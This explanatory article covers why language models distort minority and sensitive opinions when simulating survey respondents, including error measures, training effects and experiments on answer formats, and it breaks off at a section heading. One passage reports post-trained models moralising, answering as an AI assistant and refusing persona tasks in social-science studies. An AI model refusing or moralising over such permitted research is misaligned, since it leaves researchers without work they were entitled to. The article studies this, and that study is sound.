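# Why language models misrepresent minority opinion and sensitive attitudes when they simulate survey respondents

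## How language models simulate survey respondents and how their errors are measured

A simulated sample, also called a silicon sample or synthetic sample, is a set of survey answers that a language model produces in place of people. Social scientists use such samples to try out questionnaires and hypotheses, and some companies offer them as a substitute for polling. The simulated answers often come close to the national average on familiar questions, but they are less reliable for small groups, people who disagree with their own group, and strong answers on delicate subjects. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) tested digital twins, simulations of individual real people, for the Pew Research Center. The twins' answers gave a poor estimate of the public mood, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In a companion article,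 *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), Smith reported that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

### From a description of a person to a percentage

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A simulated survey uses these predictions to answer a questionnaire.

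The researcher starts with a list of people, usually the real respondents to an existing survey, because their traits already occur in roughly the right proportions. For each person, the researcher writes a persona prompt, an instruction to the model to answer as that person would. It usually describes the person by demographic traits, such as a 45-year-old Black woman in Georgia who has a college degree and leans Democratic. The survey question and its answer options follow. The researcher records the model's answer for each person and then counts the answers. If 620 of 1,000 simulated respondents choose "agree", the estimate is 62%. To get estimates for women or for Georgians, the researcher counts only those respondents.

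Researchers can record a model's answers in several ways. They can have the model write one answer per persona, or read off the probability it assigns to each option, so that a persona counts as, say, 70% "agree" and 30% "disagree". They can also ask the model what percentage of a group would pick each option. The last two methods can give different most likely answers, and *Speak vs. Know* (2026) aims to quantify this conflict. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of collecting answers across four political surveys and ten models, and found that the choice significantly affected how well the simulated answers matched those of both individuals and groups. The error in a simulated sample therefore depends on the combination of model, prompt and answer format.

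The term "silicon sample" comes from *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023). They used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters. For each participant in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 surveys, they wrote a short first-person backstory covering details such as race, gender, ideology and party. Each backstory ended with "I voted for", and they compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the candidates' names. The simulated votes correlated with the reported votes at 0.90 to 0.94 across the three elections, but matched poorly for independents.

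The backstories also served a statistical purpose. Write V for a vote and B for a background. The overall share of a vote is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds.

GPT-3 learned from internet text, and the people who write on the internet don't represent voters, so the model's own distribution of backgrounds, P(B), is wrong. Argyle and colleagues replaced it with the backgrounds in the election survey. This corrects the mix of people but not P(V | B), the opinions that the model attributes to each kind of person, and the method works only as far as those opinions are right. Vote choice in the United States is an easy test of them because party alone predicts it so well. Argyle and colleagues expressed confidence in silicon samples only for US politics.

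### Why people want simulated samples

The most obvious reason to simulate survey respondents is money. *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an article by the machine-learning researcher Ambuj Tewari published by AM 920 The Answer, mentions a provider that charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. Careful surveys cost more than quick ones. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the state of polling describes recruiting people by mailing letters to randomly chosen home addresses, with a telephone option for people reluctant to answer online.

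People have also become harder to recruit. In August 2026, 92% of the panel members whom Pew approached completed its survey, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026). But the response rate was only 3% when counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or later left it. The survey had 5,166 respondents and a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, but a group that makes up 5% of such a sample has only about 260 members and a margin of around 7 points, assuming the same precision per person. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, describe this shortage of respondents from small groups as a persistent problem in opinion research and a large part of simulation's appeal. They tested 18 models on American policy questions and found that the models performed substantially worse for such groups, including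 Black Republicans.

Finally, some questions may hurt the people who answer them. Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues note in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* that replacing human participants with a model is ethically appealing when a study is sensitive or potentially harmful. Rating abusive posts for a content moderation team is a typical case.

### What "minority" and "sensitive" mean

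Researchers use "minority" for several things that do not necessarily occur together. A minority group, such as Black adults in the United States, makes up a small share of the population surveyed. A minority opinion is an answer that few people give, either in the whole population or within one group. An extreme response is an answer at one end of a scale, such as "no trust at all".

Minority groups, minority opinions and extreme responses are distinct, and a model can succeed with one and fail with another. A member of a minority group may well hold the majority opinion, and an extreme response can be the most common answer, as it would be in a country where most people have no trust in the courts. A Black Republican belongs to a minority group and holds a minority opinion within it. A model may reproduce the average view of Black respondents but miss the views of those who disagree with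 it.

A topic is sensitive when a truthful answer could harm or embarrass the respondent. The question may pry into private matters, or the answer may cause trouble if an employer or the police learn of it, or go against what most people consider decent. Often only some of the answers are sensitive. For example, people are more reluctant to say that they didn't vote than that they did. Sensitivity also varies by place, since voicing distrust of the government is risky in some countries but common in casual conversation in others.

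Human surveys are an imperfect standard for scoring simulations on sensitive questions, because people adjust their answers to such questions. A simulated sample that matches the survey perfectly has reproduced what people are willing to tell an interviewer, which may differ from what they think.

### Measures of error

The most common measure is the average error in percentage points, which is the absolute difference between the simulated and human shares for each answer, averaged over answers or questions. The error can depend heavily on which group is measured. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) found an error of only 1.9 points on a question about how alike men and women are in the workplace. Among women who reported traditional values, however, 62.4% answered "similar" and the model's estimate was 19.7%, an error of 42.7 points. A national figure can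 hide such a gap because a small group has little effect on the total. If a group is a tenth of the population, a 30-point error for that group moves the national figure by 3 points.

A model can also miss a rare answer entirely and still have a small average error. Suppose people divide 70%, 27% and 3% over three options, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The average error is only 2 points, even though the third option is missing from the model's answers. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) found that, in questions that allow several answers, dropping a rare option adds little absolute error, while keeping a minimum probability on every option adds more.

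Average error also ignores the order of the answers on a scale. Suppose 20% of people have no trust in an institution, 30% a little, 30% some and 20% a great deal. One model moves half of the first group to "a little", and another moves the same people to "a great deal". Both have an average error of 5 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1 for the first model and 0.3 for the second, because it multiplies the share of answers that have to move by the number of steps they move. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the real and simulated running totals along the scale, is 0.1 for both.

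Researchers check whether simulated answers vary enough by dividing their variance by the variance of the human answers. A ratio below 1 means that the simulated answers are too much alike, which can happen even when the averages match. For example, if answers on a scale from 0 to 1 average 0.6 in both samples, but the variance is 0.04 in the simulated sample and 0.16 in the human one, the ratio is 0.25. Some papers instead report the ratio of standard deviations, which is the square root of the variance ratio. In this example it is 0.5, which makes the same shortfall look smaller.

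The variance ratio can miss errors when the sample contains several groups. A model may flatten the groups, showing less variety of opinion within each than really exists, and also exaggerate the differences between them. Total variance is the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between their averages, so these two errors can cancel. For example, if two groups of equal size each have a variance of 1.0 and their averages lie 0.4 apart on a five-point scale, the total variance is 1.0 + 0.04 = 1.04. A model that cuts the variance within each group to 0.4 and pushes the averages 1.6 apart produces 0.4 + 0.64, which is also 1.04. The variance ratio is then a perfect 1, even though the model has made both errors.

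Individual accuracy is the share of simulated respondents who give the same answer as the real person whose traits they were assigned. This share means little without a baseline, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares it with the accuracy of four predictors that use no language model, the simplest of which always gives the most common answer to the question. Estimates about groups can be compared with a group-average baseline, such as one that gives every group the whole survey's average answer. A model that is no more accurate than this baseline adds no information about the groups.

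Proportionate reduction in error, or PRE, builds the comparison into the score:

PRE = (E1 − E2) / E1

E1 is the number of errors that come from always giving the majority answer, and E2 is the number of errors the model makes. If 900 of 1,000 people agree with a statement, a model that predicts "agree" for everyone is right 90% of the time, but E1 and E2 are both 100, so its PRE is 0. The table compares this model with two other hypothetical ones. The second assigns "disagree" to a random tenth of the respondents. The third correctly identifies 40 of the 100 people who disagree, but also predicts "disagree" for 20 who agree.

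| Model | Simulated share agreeing | Error in that share | Variance ratio | Individual accuracy | PRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "agree" | 100% | 10 points | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Random tenth "disagree" | 90% | 0 points | 1 | 82% (expected) | −0.8 |
| Finds 40 of the 100 who disagree | 94% | 4 points | 0.63 | 92% | 0.2 |

The second model gets the overall percentages right but does not correctly predict who holds which view. A pollster who wants only the totals would choose it over the third model, which is more useful for finding out who disagrees.

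A related score, Cohen's kappa, measures agreement beyond what chance would produce given how often each answer occurs. In the preprint of *Out of One, Many* (2022), GPT-3's simulated votes agreed with those of Black respondents 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.31. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 96% agreement, because nearly all of these respondents voted the same way.

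The same conflict between measures occurs in real systems. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) had four language models answer questions about artificial intelligence in place of respondents to a European Union survey. They also trained conventional statistical models on the human answers. The conventional models predicted individuals best, but their predictions varied much less than real opinion does, because the safest guess about a person is the average for similar people, and averages vary less than individuals. Some of the language models came closer to the real spread but were wrong about the average or about individuals. Extra variation can be noise. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues chose not to combine the measures into one score, because the right measure depends on what the sample is for.

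### A check that needs no human answers

All of these measures require a human survey for comparison, which is the expense that simulation was meant to avoid. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes a coherence test that uses only the model's output. The average opinion a model gives for a population must fall within the range of opinions it gives for the groups that make up that population. If the model rates a claim's harmfulness at 2 out of 6 when answering as men and 4 when answering as women, a rating of 5 for the average person would be incoherent.

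With two groups, the average must satisfy

average = q × men + (1 − q) × women

for some q between 0 and 1, where q is the implied share of men. In the example q comes out at −0.5, and no population is minus 50% male. The weaker version of the test lets q differ from claim to claim. The stronger version asks for a single q that fits every claim on a topic, as it should if the model has one population in view.

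Neumann and colleagues applied both versions to claims about abortion, Black Americans, illegal immigration and LGBTQ people. Of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt, 12 passed the weaker version when the average had to fall between the ratings for men and women on 80% of claims, and 2 passed when the threshold was 90%. A single plausible q existed for 19 of the combinations. In a longer preprint, Neumann and colleagues (2025) note that a failure means at least one of the simulated opinions is wrong, but the test can't identify which. Models that give men and women nearly the same ratings fail more easily, because a small random variation can put the average outside the range, though the researchers resample the answers to allow for chance.

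A model can pass the coherence check and still be wrong about everyone, for example by giving the same opinion for men, women and the average person. Neumann and colleagues therefore add a second check, based on common knowledge about where men's and women's opinions differ. Men and women should agree on how harmful the claim "A circle is round" is, but disagree on some claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. One version of GPT-3.5 put men and women 0.72 points apart on the harmless claims, while GPT-4 showed no gap on those and a gap of only 0.07 points on the abortion claims.

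## Why training can lose minority opinion: the theoretical arguments

In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue that the usual way of training language models distorts the opinions the models attribute to demographic groups. They give three reasons: much of the text about a group comes from outsiders, training favours the most common answers, and a prompt that names an identity treats that identity as fixed. The second reason bears most directly on minority opinion, but it needs correcting because the basic training objective also rewards a model for predicting rare answers.

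### Text about a group and text by its members

Language models learn from text that rarely records who wrote it. A Black woman who posts about a tax bill usually doesn't mention that she is a Black woman, so the model has little chance to link her opinion to her identity. The words "a Black woman" are more likely to appear in text about Black women, which anyone may have written. A persona prompt uses the same words, so it may produce an out-group portrayal, one that matches what outsiders say about the group better than what its members say.

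*Large Language Models Cannot Replace Human Participants* (2024), a shorter workshop paper by the same researchers, mentions two exceptions, autobiographies and texts signed with a name that suggests the author's race or gender. It also gives autism as an example of outsiders dominating the record, since for a long time most writing about autistic people treated autism as a medical problem.

For example, when Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 how a person with impaired vision views immigration, it wrote about being unable to see the crowds at the border. A sighted person imagining blindness might write this, but poor eyesight has little to do with immigration policy.

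Much of the training text about a group may come from outsiders, whatever the group's size. White Americans rarely comment on their own race because they tend to see it as the norm, so other people may write much of the text that mentions whiteness. Non-binary people and people with impaired vision are in a similar position because outsiders often discuss them.

Prompting a model with an identity also essentialises that identity, treating it as a fixed trait that shapes everything a person thinks. GPT-4 opened some answers with "Hey sis" when answering as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when answering as a White man.

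### The comparison with human participants

Wang and colleagues tested these ideas on 16 American identities based on race, gender, race and gender combined, age, or disability. For each identity they recruited 100 members of the group and 100 outsiders who answered as they thought a member would, for a total of 3,200 participants. The researchers also collected 100 answers per persona and question from each of four models available in 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. They included Wizard Vicuna Uncensored because its developers had removed moralising answers from its training data.

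One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society. Others asked for political opinions on the topics where the groups differed most in an existing survey. The rest were labelling tasks, such as explaining whether a post was offensive. All answers were in free text, and the researchers compared them using six measures based on shared wording, sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and a five-point scale. People placed their own answers on the scale, and GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers.

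Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons per persona for the question about life in America. The simulated answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of these for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The two political questions gave 48 comparisons per persona. The simulated answers were closer to the outsiders' in 32 of these for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. There was no such effect in the labelling tasks, since neither people's answers nor the models' varied much with identity.

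These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, partly because the six measures all use the same answers and so aren't independent tests. The human insiders and outsiders also often didn't differ significantly from each other, so a model could hardly resemble one much more than the other. The difference was clearer for Black people and Black women, but Wang and colleagues don't list either among the personas that most resembled outsiders' imitations. The results therefore support the argument for some groups but not for marginalised groups in general.

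The evidence of flattening is much more consistent. On nearly every measure of variety, all four models gave more uniform answers than the group's own members did. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the scale.

The researchers also tried three alternatives to the standard prompt:

- **Names.** They replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. This usually brought the answers for Black men and women closer to those of group members, though not for Black men on Llama-2. It helped less for White men and women.
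- **Higher temperature.** Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 1 to 1.4 made GPT-4 incoherent, and its answers surpassed human variety only in their number of unusual words, many of which were nonsense.
- **Other personas.** For brainstorming tasks, they tried personality types, star signs, political leanings and random personal details. On every model, at least one of these produced as wide a range of answers as demographic personas did. The researchers compared these answers only with other simulated answers, so the result doesn't show that such personas are more realistic.

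### Why misrepresentation can be a harm

On the question about life in America, the models' answers for White people resembled outsiders' imitations most consistently. Wang and colleagues still worry more about non-binary people and people with impaired vision, because they think the harm of a false portrayal depends on a group's history.

Some researchers compare simulating survey respondents to speaking for other people. Carers and relatives of autistic people have often pushed for medical treatment, while many autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. In some studies, blindfolded sighted people have stood in for blind people, although someone who has just put on a blindfold doesn't get around as a blind person does. A simulated sample that repeats outsiders' views may likewise displace people with first-hand experience and give those views the authority of a survey.

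Flattening is harmful for a related reason. If every simulated non-binary person complains that others ignore their pronouns, the sample leaves out non-binary people who use "he" or "she" or who face other difficulties. If simulated women all give similar answers, the sample hides the differences between Black and White women. Flattening may also affect some groups more than others. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a literature review, describes work by Lee and colleagues (2024) in which models portrayed socially subordinate groups, especially racial ones, as more uniform than dominant groups.

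Wang and colleagues argue that even if a more accurate model removed these harms, someone would still have to decide which people a study no longer needs to ask. This objection is strongest when only members of a group are qualified to answer, as with a question about what life is like as a woman. It is much weaker for labelling tasks, and they accept that simulation may be justified for pilot studies, or when taking part would distress people or cost too much.

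### Does learning to predict text flatten opinion?

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to cross-entropy, the standard objective for training a model to predict text. Cross-entropy penalises the model by −log q for each piece of text, where q is the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. Suppose that a group splits 70%, 20% and 10% over answers A, B and C, and that the training text reflects this split. The average penalty is

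−(0.7 log q(A) + 0.2 log q(B) + 0.1 log q(C)),

which is lowest when the model's probabilities are exactly 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A model that gives C a probability of zero incurs an infinite penalty as soon as C appears. With enough representative text, then, learning to predict preserves the minority opinion. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*: cross-entropy encourages a model to give answers in proportion to their frequency in the training text.

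Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a model gave its favoured answers too much probability overall, training should correct the excess, because scaling those probabilities down would reduce the training penalty. They reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that its probabilities were well calibrated before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterwards. But calibration is a weak guarantee, because a model that assigns equal probability to everything can pass their test without having learned anything about a group.

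The flattening must therefore come from limited data, from later training, or from how researchers sample answers from the model. The last is the easiest to check. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are squared, so 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, or about 91%, 7% and 2% after rescaling. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 100%.

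The table shows what happens to the 70/20/10 group under each setting. The last column is the chance that a simulated answer matches the answer of a randomly chosen group member. For faithful sampling, this is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54.

| How the model answers | Simulated split | Average prediction penalty | Individual matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful sampling | 70/20/10 | 0.80 | 54% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 91/7/2 | 0.99 | 65% |
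| Always the likeliest answer | 100/0/0 | Infinite | 70% |

The prediction penalty and the match rate rank the three methods in opposite orders. Training a model only to predict text therefore favors keeping minority opinion, but rewarding it for matching individuals does the opposite.

Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1, so temperature can't explain the flattening they found. Their experiment also can't separate the effects of limited data from those of later training, because all four models had further training after learning to predict text.

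### The accuracy-optimisation hypothesis

In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) propose that models understate the variety of opinion because training rewards them for giving the answer most likely to be right. They call this the accuracy-optimisation hypothesis. "Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose views people adopt without reflection.

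Their proof generalises the last column of the table. If a share pᵢ of a group holds opinion i, and the model gives that opinion with probability qᵢ, the chance of a match is the sum of pᵢqᵢ. This sum is a weighted average of the shares, so it can't exceed the largest share. The model reaches that maximum by always giving the most common opinion. The rival explanation, which Li and colleagues call the biased-sample hypothesis, is that the training text over-represents some opinions because not everyone has the same chance to publish or spread their views.

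The proof is correct, but it applies only to a system rewarded for matches. Li and colleagues treat accuracy and likelihood as much the same training goal, but the two can conflict, as in the example above. Their hypothesis is therefore more plausible for later training than for learning to predict text.

They tested GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models on questions about abortion and unauthorised immigrants from the 2020 American National Election Studies. The 395 personas combined sex, race, education and religion. The researchers used the models' answer probabilities instead of sampling answers, so temperature played no part. Averaged over the population, the match rates were:

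| Method | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful sampling of each group's real answers | 44% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 55% |
| Always each group's most common real answer | 56% | 59% |

GPT-4 matched more people than a faithful sample would have, as the hypothesis predicts. It also gave more than 95% of the probability to a single answer for about 80% of personas on abortion and nearly all personas on immigration. For the human groups, the figures were 40% and 30%, and even these are probably too high because the survey had only about 16 respondents per combination of traits, and a group with one respondent is always unanimous. GPT-4's match rate on abortion still fell well short of the maximum, which suggests that it often gave an answer other than the group's most common one.

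Another result suggests that biased training text is not the whole explanation. When the persona specified only sex, GPT-4 mostly chose the option that abortion should always be a woman's personal choice. When it also specified race, education and religion, the most common answer was that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. For some questions, combining the answers of detailed personas gave more variety than asking about the broad group directly, so the model could produce opinions that were missing from its answer for the broad group. But the extra variety may not be accurate, since a model that exaggerates the influence of religion would also produce it.

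### How training on preferences magnifies a majority

After a language model has learned to predict text, post-training teaches it to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. In a common form, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that this rewards the model for producing high-scoring answers with high probability, regardless of how common those answers were in the text it first learned from.

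Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) calculate the size of the effect in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. Suppose that a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B. The usual reward model then scores A higher by log(p/(1 − p)). Developers also penalise the language model for moving away from the base model, the version that has only learned to predict text. If this penalty has weight β, the ideal result of training is

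odds of A over B = base model's odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the formula raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. If the base model favours neither answer, an 80/20 split among raters becomes 99.9999/0.0001, and even a 55/45 split becomes about 88/12. The model would reproduce the raters' split only at β = 1.

Slocum and colleagues attribute this loss of variety to the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the goal of maximising reward, which the penalty counteracts. The formula supports the second explanation, because a larger β reduces the majority's advantage. But Slocum and colleagues do identify a real problem with the penalty. A single number controls both how varied the answers are and how close they stay to the base model, so developers can't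 adjust these separately.

The base model's imbalance can also persist. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse". Suppose the base model gives A 99% of the time and B 1%, but 70% of raters prefer B. Even at β = 1, the trained model would give B only about 2% of the time. If the base model gave B no probability at all, this kind of training could not raise it above zero.

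These formulas describe the ideal end point of training, which real training may not reach. They also concern what raters want from an assistant, which may differ from the raters' own opinions. A persona prompt could in principle override the assistant's usual answer, but Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) report in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that training models towards one side of a disagreement also weakened their ability to express the other side when told to.

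### Why small groups lose more

A small group usually produces less text, so its rarer opinions may be missing from the training data. If a tenth of its members hold an opinion and only five members have written about the topic, the chance that none of the five holds it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With 50 writers, the chance is about 0.5%. Few of these texts will mention the author's identity, so even fewer examples will connect the group with the opinion.

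Combinations of traits are rarer than the individual traits. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This result applies to arbitrary facts and doesn't carry over directly to opinions, because a model can partly infer a person's opinions from those of similar people. That inference is least reliable for people whose views differ from what their traits suggest, such as Black Republicans.

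Falling back on similar people produces a different error from flattening. Suppose 90% of a small group favours a policy, but only 20% of similar people do. A model that averages the two would estimate 55% support. Its simulated answers would vary more than the group's real ones and would not show the group's near-consensus.

Pooling raters' preferences puts small groups at a further disadvantage. Suppose a group makes up 5% of raters, and 90% of its members and 30% of everyone else prefer answer B. Then 33% of all raters prefer B. With β = 0.1 and a neutral base model, the formula implies that the trained model gives B less than 0.1% of the time. The group's view would survive only if training taught the model to answer differently when a prompt asks for that view.

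### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation makes a prediction that the others do not:

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Outsiders wrote the text | Answers resemble outsiders' imitations, most of all for groups that outsiders often discuss, whatever their size |
| The text is scarce or biased | The base model already misses the opinion, and more text by members of the group helps |
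| Later training rewards common or preferred answers | The base model includes the opinion, and post-training removes it |
| Researchers sample at a low temperature | The model's probabilities include the opinion, but its written answers rarely do |

Rewarding a model for accuracy should move its answers towards each group's most common opinion, whereas training it on pooled preferences should move its answers for all groups towards the same one, the raters' favourite.

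Researchers need to compare the same model before and after post-training to separate the effects of pretraining text from those of later training. Sorensen and colleagues did this for several families of models and found that nearly every base model came closer to the human distribution of answers than its post-trained version did.

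## Experiments on model training, persona prompts and answer format

Other experiments have tested which answers a model loses in post-training and whether it could still produce them if asked differently, which Sorensen and colleagues' comparison does not show. These experiments change the training, the persona or the answer format and keep the rest as similar as possible.

### The same models before and after post-training

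*Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral AI. Each prompt gave a persona an identity and an attitude towards a group, such as a Christian who dislikes atheists. The model then completed a sentence giving the persona's opinion of that group. The identities covered gender, race, religion, sexuality and political party, with favourite colour as a harmless control.

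The base models almost always stayed in character. On the same prompts, the post-trained models moralised in about 40% of their answers and wrote as an AI assistant in about two-thirds. Telling them not to do so reduced the share of answers written as an AI assistant to about a quarter, but made outright refusals more common.

Even with that instruction, the post-trained models expressed the attitude in the prompt only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the base models. Most of the gap came from prompts that specified dislike. These made up a third of the prompts, and about a third of the base models' answers contained something negative, but only 9% of the post-trained models' did. When the persona liked the other group, the two versions gave similar results, and for neutral personas the post-trained models did slightly better. Since the prompt stated the opinion, a lack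 of information about the group can't explain why the post-trained models expressed so little dislike.

When Lyman and colleagues asked the same personas about cargo shorts, the gap was much smaller, and the post-trained models were slightly more likely to give an opinion. Yet one of the largest gaps concerned people whose favourite colour is orange, green or purple, even though favourite colours are hardly a sensitive subject. Post-training therefore seems to have discouraged judgements about groups of people more than opinions in general. Political parties were an exception, since post-training barely changed how often the models gave an opinion about them or how often those opinions matched the prompt.

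A second experiment compared the models with 1,322 Americans who had each listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. The models almost never refused this task, but post-training still changed the content of their answers. It overcorrected the base models' errors in tone, making the lists too positive. It also made the words less extreme, which took them further from the human answers. Both the human respondents and the base models described Republicans more harshly than Democrats, and post-training greatly reduced this difference.

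Post-training also helped in some ways. Most of the post-trained models wrote four words and stopped, while the base models tended to keep writing. The post-trained models' lists mentioned social groups about as often as people's lists did, and in most cases made the simulated author's own party easier to recognise, as it was in the human data.

In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers and decisions. They found that instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, improved predictions when most people gave the same answer and worsened them when people disagreed. They attribute this to two opposing effects of the tuning, which makes models follow the task better but also concentrates their predictions on fewer answers.

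When few people disagree, a model that gives everyone the majority's answer makes only a small error, so the improvement on consensus questions could occur even if the model leaves out minority opinion.

In Hu and colleagues' overall scores, 0 means that a model did no better than giving every option an equal share, and 100 is a perfect match. Qwen2.5-72B scored 13 before instruction tuning and 28 after it, whereas the tuned version of the much smaller OLMo 2 7B scored −21, worse than its base model. But these scores reflect the answer format as well as the training, because Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from the base models and had the tuned models write percentages.

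### Answering as people and describing them

A pollster who only needs percentages could ask the model what share of a group would choose each option, instead of having it role-play respondents. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on base and post-trained versions of three open models. They used 59 questions about economic inequality from a 2019 Pew survey and asked about Americans in general and six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes.

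To simulate respondents, each model wrote 100 free-text answers per question and group, and another language model matched these to the survey's options. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers, measured in steps along the scale. Spreading the answers equally across the options would give a distance of 0.582.

| Model | Answering as people: base | Answering as people: post-trained | Stating percentages: base | Stating percentages: post-trained |
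|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Post-training made all three models worse at answering as people. It made two of them clearly better at stating percentages and left the smallest about the same.

The base models' simulated answers were still not very accurate. Total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the human distribution, was 25% to 27% for the base models and 37% to 46% for the post-trained ones. Splitting answers equally among the options would score 27%. The base models did better than an equal split on the Wasserstein distance mainly because their misplaced answers were only about one step away on the scale.

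Post-training also made the models exaggerate differences between groups. The base models showed differences about 70% as large as the real ones, while the post-trained models showed differences about twice as large as the real ones and were worse at reproducing which groups differed most. Within each group, a post-trained model's answers shared 8 to 14 times as much of their two-word phrasing with one another, even though the researchers had set the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

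Post-training did more damage to the simulation of very conservative people than of very liberal people. Averaged over the three models, it raised the total variation distance from 28% to 50% for very conservative people, and from 27% to 40% for very liberal people.

The researchers prompted the base models to continue an interview transcript, but instructed the post-trained models to answer as a survey participant. They also could not use 13% to 21% of the base models' answers. Some of the difference between the two versions may come from the prompts or from discarding those answers.

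In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) used a simpler test to separate describing a distribution from simulating it. They told models how likely a biased coin was to land heads and had them simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated odds. The results were much closer to those odds when the models wrote a sequence of 30 flips or stated the percentages.

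The same thing happened with opinions. Meister and colleagues used survey questions from the United States and other countries, along with a new survey on how likely Americans were to read particular books. These are the average total variation distances for three of the models, all post-trained:

| Model | Token probabilities | 30 written answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.0% | 27.8% | 22.9% |
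| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.5% | 31.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 49.5% | 32.8% | 24.4% |

Assigning every answer an equal share would give an error of 36.3%, so the token probabilities were less accurate than a guess made with no information. Even 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would have an average error of 11.5%, so chance explains part of the difference between the last two columns. It can't explain the much larger errors in the token probabilities.

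In *Speak vs. Know*, three open models answered World Values Survey questions as people from 66 countries and regions. On 37% of questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability. Neither method was consistently better at identifying people's most common answer, but the stated percentages did better overall because they were more spread out. On a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (all answers are equally common), the human answers averaged 0.77, the stated percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and the token probabilities 0.17 to 0.51.

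The paper proposes a weighted average of the two, which made the most likely answer agree with the token probabilities 96% of the time instead of 72%. But the average distance from the human answers rose from 28.8% to 33.8%. The adjusted percentages better describe what the model would answer, but are somewhat less accurate about people.

The model therefore has some of the missing variety but doesn't express it when it answers as a person. Other information seems to be missing from the model itself. When Meister and colleagues showed the models a group's real answers to five similar questions, accuracy improved for every model except GPT-3.5. Without those examples, the models relied on stereotypes. They predicted that 13% of Democrats would be "very unlikely" to read a given book, when the real figure was 33%.

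The stated percentages are also only modestly more accurate than human guesses. On the two American datasets, GPT-4's percentages were off by 20.4%, compared with 25.0% for people who guessed how the same groups would answer.

Meister and colleagues suggest having the model state percentages and using a separate program to draw simulated answers from them. This would restore the variety of answers to each question, but drawing every answer independently would lose the connections between answers to different questions. The sample couldn't show, for example, whether people who want higher taxes also want more public spending.

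### Whether personas help

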